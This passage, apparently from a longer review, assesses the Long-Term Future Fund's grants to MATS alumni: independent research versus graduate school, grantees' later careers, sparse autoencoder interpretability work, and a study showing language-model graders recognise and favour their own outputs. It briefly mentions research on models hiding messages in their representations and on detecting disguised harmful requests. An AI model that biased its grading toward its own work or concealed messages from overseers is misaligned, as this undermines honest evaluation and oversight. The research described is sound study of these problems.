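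Eth acknowledged several simplifications, including that stipends may rise and that careers end. Assuming a 30-year career lowers the $1 million only to about $943,000, but assuming a ten-year career lowers it to $614,000, which matters to anyone who expects AI to replace researchers soon. Eth also took 10% as the long-run return on US shares after inflation, but that is closer to the return before inflation, and the real return is nearer 7%. At 7%, the cost of the researcher rises to $1.43 million in 2023 and about $2 million in 2028. Each of these corrections changes the result by less than a factor of two.

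More seriously, Eth calculated what a researcher costs but got the value by assuming that funders had set their bar correctly, so the result can't be evidence that marginal grants are worthwhile. Eth made a similar point in a footnote, noting that a researcher who is barely worth funding may add very little once the stipend is subtracted.

The argument about talent can hold under weaker conditions than this, because even a small chance of finding an exceptional researcher can justify a grant. Suppose a six-month grant costs $50,000 and produces nothing useful in itself. Suppose also that an exceptional researcher's work is worth $10 million and funding that person indefinitely costs $1 million, which leaves a surplus of $9 million. Finding one such researcher in 180 grants would cover the cost of all of them.

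That figure is encouraging, but it includes only people the field would otherwise have lost. The fund also has to recognise them after six months and stop paying most of the others. Gleave expected most grants to individuals to be one-offs and said that the bar for renewals tended to be higher, so the fund was at least trying to do this. The argument also gives no reason to prefer independent work, because a job would reveal talent too, perhaps sooner, since a manager would be watching.

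### Personal costs and graduate school

Working alone can be unpleasant as well as unproductive. After a year and a half of rejections from many alignment organisations, one recipient of a small LTFF grant wrote of being sick of having no colleagues and had applied for another grant without enthusiasm. Hobbhahn pointed out that a degree ends with a certificate, while independent researchers must create their own proof of what they have learned. Short grants made working alone harder. In 2023, when the fund took an average of two months to reply, someone on a four-month grant would have had to apply for the next one halfway through.

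In 2021 a fund manager and a critic argued over whether graduate school was better than independent research. The critic had taken Gleave's higher bar to mean that the fund was sceptical of independent researchers. The manager denied this, but thought independence was "a pretty big trap" for some people that could waste their abilities and leave them with bad experiences.

The critic replied that graduate school was even worse on both counts, citing research on graduate students' mental health, and added that a PhD lasts five to ten times as long. The manager was also more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research, but doubted that the risk grew in proportion to the time, since many people quit a PhD that doesn't suit them. The critic then suggested reminding grantees that they could stop at any point and return the rest of the money. The managers confirmed in the 2023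 AMA that grantees could do this and sometimes did.

Two years after that exchange, the fund compared the two paths directly. Zhang and colleagues describe a $40,680 grant to Gabriel Mukobi for nine months of tuition on a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, focused on technical research that could help AI governance. Some managers doubted the proposed research and were unsure about paying for master's degrees at all. They compared Mukobi with marginal MATS graduates and decided in Mukobi's favour.

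The fund managers thought Mukobi was more self-motivated than the median MATS graduate and better at coming up with strategic directions. Independent research requires both qualities, but the managers still saw the university setting as an advantage. They expected a master's student to face lower risks and less personal hardship than an independent researcher, because universities offer more social support and more safeguards for mental health. The degree would also help with a later PhD or a policy career. But Mukobi might get less mentoring in alignment than a scholar on the MATS extension.

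Mukobi produced several publications, applied to six PhD programmes and was admitted to four, and finished three months early without needing the whole grant. But Mukobi already had top grades and had founded Stanford's AI alignment group, and might have done well on either path. The managers also thought a master's degree was easier on students than a PhD, so their decision is compatible with the 2021 manager's doubts about graduate school.

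Mentoring mattered on both paths. In the 2023 AMA, Zhang wrote that most of the fund's grantees in academia did not really want to become professors, and that they had often chosen graduate school because it was one of the few places with good technical mentoring in areas close to AI safety.

### MATS's view and the later debate

Kidd's case for MATS also rested on mentoring and support. Kidd wrote that many applicants MATS rejected were very capable but could not find better options, and that independent research was worse for them. Kidd expected that without such programmes, junior researchers would apply for funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor. Critics said the field lacked the jobs and money for all of MATS's alumni. Kidd replied in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* that some alumni projects were attracting funding and hiring. On this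 view, a grant is most useful when it funds someone between one supportive setting and the next.

By November 2025, Kidd was more concerned about a lack of founders. Kidd reported in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. Kidd partly blamed a culture that rewards "lone genius" technical work more than building organisations.

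Lowe Lundin, who leads the LTFF's successor, similarly argued in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (August 2026) that the field had many ways to find and train people but too few organisations to employ them. Lundin applies Eth's argument about talent mainly to founders, expecting most of the new fund's grants to achieve little and a few large successes to justify the rest.

Oliver Habryka disagreed with much of Kidd's post. Habryka said that people who only wanted the field to grow could join large organisations such as Anthropic, which "can consume tons of talent", but thought the consequences would often be bad. Habryka also worried that rapid growth attracts people who are good at getting selected, which makes every application harder to judge. Habryka thought the median MATS participant had become weaker over the last few cohorts.

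Kidd answered that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and only 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings and job placements had improved. Habryka replied that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the process. They were partly judging different qualities. Kidd agreed that mentors increasingly wanted people who could carry out machine-learning research and cared less about applicants' grasp of AI safety strategy, but saw this as a good thing. If Habryka is right about the trend, the graduates of 2022–24 were better candidates for independent research than later ones, because people without a manager need strategic judgement more than employees do.

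The reasons former fund manager Caleb Parikh gave in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* do not include disappointment with what individual grantees had produced, and they do not amount to a rejection of independent research.

### Evidence that could settle the argument

Gleave wanted case studies of major breakthroughs and research on academic incentives, but did not expect a definitive answer. The fund's own records could have helped more. Because the fund raised its funding threshold several times between late 2022 and September 2023, it probably rejected some applicants whose scores would have earned a grant a few months earlier. Comparing them a couple of years later with funded applicants who had similar scores would give a rough idea of how much difference a grant makes.

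Testing Gleave's main claim would require a different comparison, between people who narrowly won a job at an AI safety organisation and people who narrowly missed one and took a grant instead. Eth's argument depends much less on average output than on whether a few grantees became outstanding, whether the field would have lost them without a grant, and whether the fund noticed them in time to renew it. The argument about incentives would be stronger if independent researchers had often started lines of work that organisations later adopted.

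Nobody at the fund seems to have made these comparisons. In the 2023 AMA, Zhang wrote that funders in the effective altruism movement should do "careful retroactive evaluations" of their grants but were not competent enough to do them.

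## What the funded graduates went on to do

Neither payout report covers what the recipients of the 20 labelled grants did afterwards, and the available evidence from later grants, papers and professional pages is patchy. The fund's best-known research success, the work on sparse autoencoders, is also mostly outside the labelled set because the grants behind it barely mention MATS.

### A partial tally

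The labelled grants went to at most 23 people, 20 of them named. The table counts each person once.

| Known next step | People | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Published a paper on the funded subject | 1 | Panickssery |
| Turned the project into an organisation | 4 | Hänni, Kozaronek, Laurito, Kaklamanos |
| Stayed independent on a further LTFF grant | 3 | Pochinkov, Udell, Feuillade-Montixi |
| Named but not yet traced | 12 | Gillen, MacDermott, Ng, Dombrowski, Mathwin, Wynroe, Ewart, Tzfati, Baker, van der Weij, Sheshadri, Ensign |
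| Anonymous | 3 | |

Eight of the 20 named people therefore have a known next step. The other 12 did not necessarily fail, since a fuller search of papers and profiles would probably move many of them into the rows above. It would also add a missing row for people who joined an existing organisation, as several of the 12 probably did, judging by the MATS alumni survey described below.

Information about the three who stayed independent stops at the end of their second grants. Feuillade-Montixi is a borderline case because the second grant went to a company. But the grant's description covers one person's research on "model psychology" and evaluation, which sounds more like independent work than a new organisation.

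### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units for explaining what the model does. One suggested cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. This works only if few features are active at once.

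Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that takes a list of activations x and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of learned directions f:

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

Training adjusts the directions and weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

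‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

The first term penalises errors in the copy, the second penalises using many directions at once, and α sets the balance between them. The hope is that each learned direction will then stand for one thing a person can understand.

The team used two small open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so people on personal stipends could afford to do this research.

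To score a direction, the team had GPT-4 read passages where the direction was active and describe it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the direction's activity in other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. On average, the learned directions scored higher than random directions, the model's own coordinates and two standard statistical methods, but the lead shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. Some individual scores were low, and the first five directions in one layer ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

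Some directions also had the expected effects. Removing one that responded to apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict the "s" in words like "let's". But the directions missed much of the information in the layer. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

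#### What the fund paid for

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" has three joint first authors: Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Smith, who publishes as Logan Riggs. Only Cunningham lists MATS as an affiliation, and the acknowledgements credit the fund only with supporting Smith. Ewart's grant for a MATS extension came the following spring. Of the other two authors, Robert Huben had an Open Philanthropy grant and Lee Sharkey worked at Apollo Research. MATS and the fund both contributed to the paper, but with less overlap than there first appears to be.

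According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund had paid Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, or about $160,000, and had supported Cunningham for the same work. But Smith's two grants in 2022 were for language-model tools to help alignment researchers and for shard theory, an account of how training shapes a system's values. Cunningham's $20,000 grant in October 2022 was for preventing models from hiding messages in their representations. The fund made the two grants explicitly for the new line of work, $40,000 to Smith and $35,923 to Cunningham, in October 2023, the month after the paper appeared.

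The fund seems to have backed people who then found better projects than the ones they had proposed. This is a point in favour of the open-ended grants it was making in 2022, though one good example isn't enough to tell how often this happened.

#### The dispute over Anthropic's parallel work

Linch Zhang, who claimed no expertise in the field, called the work by independent researchers and Anthropic "some of the most meaningful advances" in AI safety and interpretability in 2023. Anthropic published its own sparse autoencoder paper that October. A senior figure in technical AI safety, whom Zhang did not name, read a draft and objected strongly. This person thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building on the method, and the independent paper did not. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing.

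One of the independent team's co-authors compared the two teams' work in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. Both teams had followed an earlier report by Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. Anthropic trained its autoencoders on 8 billion tokens (fragments of text), while the independent team used 10 million. Anthropic also restarted directions that had stopped responding to anything. But it studied a language model with one layer, while the independent team's models had 6 and 24 layers.

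The senior figure made a fair point about thoroughness, but the independent team had shown that the method worked in more realistic models. The co-author thought each team was pleased to find the other because the two results were a form of replication.

Anthropic developed the method independently within weeks, so the field would almost certainly have had it without the grants. The grants may have made more difference to careers. Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired some of the fund's independent researchers in this area, and Cunningham, at least, fits that description. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) lists Cunningham in its references as a co-author of Anthropic's larger follow-up paper of May 2024, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) credits Cunningham with work on training the same kind of autoencoder. This is close to what Adam Gleave had wanted from such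 grants, a trial period that ends with something to show an employer.

Smith, listed as Riggs Smith on the funding site Manifund, reports having worked on ambitious interpretability since the 2023 paper, most recently on a type of model designed to be easier to interpret.

#### How researchers regard the method now

The 2023 paper later appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and the method spread quickly. By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) covered 138 studies in its survey.

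Many of the recent findings are disappointing, though. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (a different Smith), tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including disguised ones. The team compared the autoencoders with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled examples. The probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of disguise that were not in their training data. A classifier using a single direction learned by an autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 directions could, but did distinctly worse than the probes on the new disguises.

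The team made fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They still found them useful for exploring odd behaviour and spotting flaws in datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives a less favourable assessment of the latter use, since simple baselines found poor data about as well.

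In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe experiments in which autoencoders trained on randomised language models got interpretability scores similar to those for real ones. A high average score therefore need not mean that the directions reflect anything the model has learned. The independent team relied heavily on such scores in the 2023 paper, although it also tested what happened when it changed or removed particular directions.

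The survey also covers absorption, a flaw in which a broad direction can fail to activate when it should because a more specialised one activates instead. Joseph Bloom, another independent researcher supported by the fund, co-wrote a paper on absorption.

Cunningham and colleagues had hoped their methods would be a step towards a complete list of a model's features, good enough to guarantee that the model would not deceive anyone. That goal now looks remote. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still calls the autoencoders a popular tool, but notes that it is hard to tell whether they have found a model's true features without knowing what those features are. The fund helped to start a large and useful line of research, and Zhang's praise was fair for 2023, but the practical benefits for safety have so far been modest.

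### From a MATS project to an organisation

The Hänni team stayed together and became Cadenza Labs. Its six-month grant, made in March 2023, would have run out around September, and the group then sought new funding. The fund's bar for grants was near its peak that month, even as Marius Hobbhahn was calling for much more funding for the team's line of research. A group that starts on a six-month grant also has to begin raising money before it has much to show.

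Leap Laboratories received $195,000 in seed funding for its first year. Jessica Rumbelow planned to build an interpretability tool for any kind of model. Matthew Gray, who evaluated the grant, thought trends in AI development made such methods necessary. He added in the payout report by Bergal and colleagues that the anomalous tokens Rumbelow had found at MATS illustrated a strength of interpretability research, since others could easily verify and replicate the finding.

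Rumbelow was still active in the field in 2025. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists Rumbelow as a co-author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Bloom, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, who had all received LTFF money for independent research, are also co-authors. This is some evidence that the fund was good at spotting people who would stay in the field, but it does not show how Leap Laboratories fared as an organisation.

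### The spring 2024 extension

Seven of the labelled grants went to people starting or already in the April to July 2024 extension. Arjun Panickssery, who received $34,100 to study the safety implications of self-recognition in language models, has the clearest result.

Developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, and these graders tend to favour their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) investigates whether graders do this because they recognise their writing. The team had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. They then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model. In one test the model had to pick the summary it had written, and in another it had to pick the better summary.

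Swapping the order of the two summaries changed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time, so the researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the model's confidence. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The other two models also scored above 50% overall, but Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its own summaries only from those written by people.

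To investigate the cause, the team trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on 500 articles brought both above 90% accuracy, and the better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. The same relationship held for versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, which suggests that the training itself did not create the pattern. The team also checked whether models preferred the trained versions' summaries simply because they were better, and found that on average models slightly preferred the original versions' summaries.

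In another test, the researchers told the models who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. With one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring whichever summary was labeled as their own. Neither the other collection nor Llama 2 showed a clear effect.

Panickssery and colleagues called this initial evidence, because their experiments could not rule out every other explanation for the link. They also had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, and a model may sometimes be right to prefer its own. Another team, which included Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, had tried a similar test on short fables during a research sprint in 2023. GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, which scored below 50%, so the ability may depend a lot on the task. Later researchers examined whether the preference is deserved. On a set of mathematics problems, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves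 for a Reason?* (2025) reports average self-preference scores from 1.7 for the smallest Qwen model tested to 55.2 for the largest.

The paper came out in April 2024, the month after the award and the month the extension began, so most of the work must have been finished already. The acknowledgements don't mention the fund. The paper is therefore better evidence of whom the fund chose than of what the grant produced. The grant paid for whatever work Panickssery did next on the subject.

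*Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a 2026 MATS analysis, has the best figures for the extension as a whole. It counts each scholar in the last cohort they attended. Of the 25 scholars in cohort 5.1, which appears to be the spring 2024 extension, 19 had since published at least one paper, compared with 14 of the 26 whose last cohort was winter 2023–24. The LTFF paid for 30 scholars' extensions that spring, so many of the 25 were probably its grantees.

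The rates are 76% and 54%, and the gap is in the same direction in each of the next three pairs of cohorts. Extra months do help people finish papers, which was the purpose of the extension. But MATS also selected scholars for the extension based on their research plans and their mentors' endorsements, so this group would probably have published more anyway.

### What alumni reported

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran up to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable.

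About 68% of survey respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a LessWrong post, and 78% thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS".

Some comments support the warnings about working alone. One respondent called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" when explaining why the connections made at MATS mattered so much. Another had spent years applying for any AI safety job that fitted their constraints and found short-term grants "too stressful". When MATS asked what would help most, 46% wanted introductions to research collaborators and 39% wanted job recommendations.

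These numbers are encouraging for MATS, but they don't measure the fund's effect. The survey does not separate LTFF grantees from people who had other funders, a job or a university place. The answers are self-reported, including the guesses about what would have happened without the programme. A paper published during MATS also counts towards the 68%, even if its author never received a grant.

Replies were voluntary too, and alumni with good news may have been more likely to answer. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 35 reported working or interning in alignment. If none of those who didn't reply were doing so, the true share would be 22%, and if all of them were, it would be 76%. The actual figure is unlikely to be near either end. The survey also came too early for the spring 2024 grantees.

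MATS's 2026 data cover more people than the survey. Of the 295 people in the eight cohorts from winter 2023–24 to cohort 8.1, 203 (69%) had published at least one paper since the programme. This is almost the same as the survey's share, although the survey also counted forum posts. In the most recent cohort, 9.0, only 12 of 87 had published a paper, but its members had had about six months to do so.

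In a manual review of 647 alumni profiles from nine AI safety and governance fellowships, only 15 of the 218 MATS alumni (6.9%) had gone on to another fellowship, compared with 11.1% across all nine programmes. The reviewer also estimated, from quick personal judgements, that roughly 4.5% of alumni across the nine programmes worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. Neither dataset records who paid for the months between a fellowship and the next job, the period the LTFF's grants were meant to cover.
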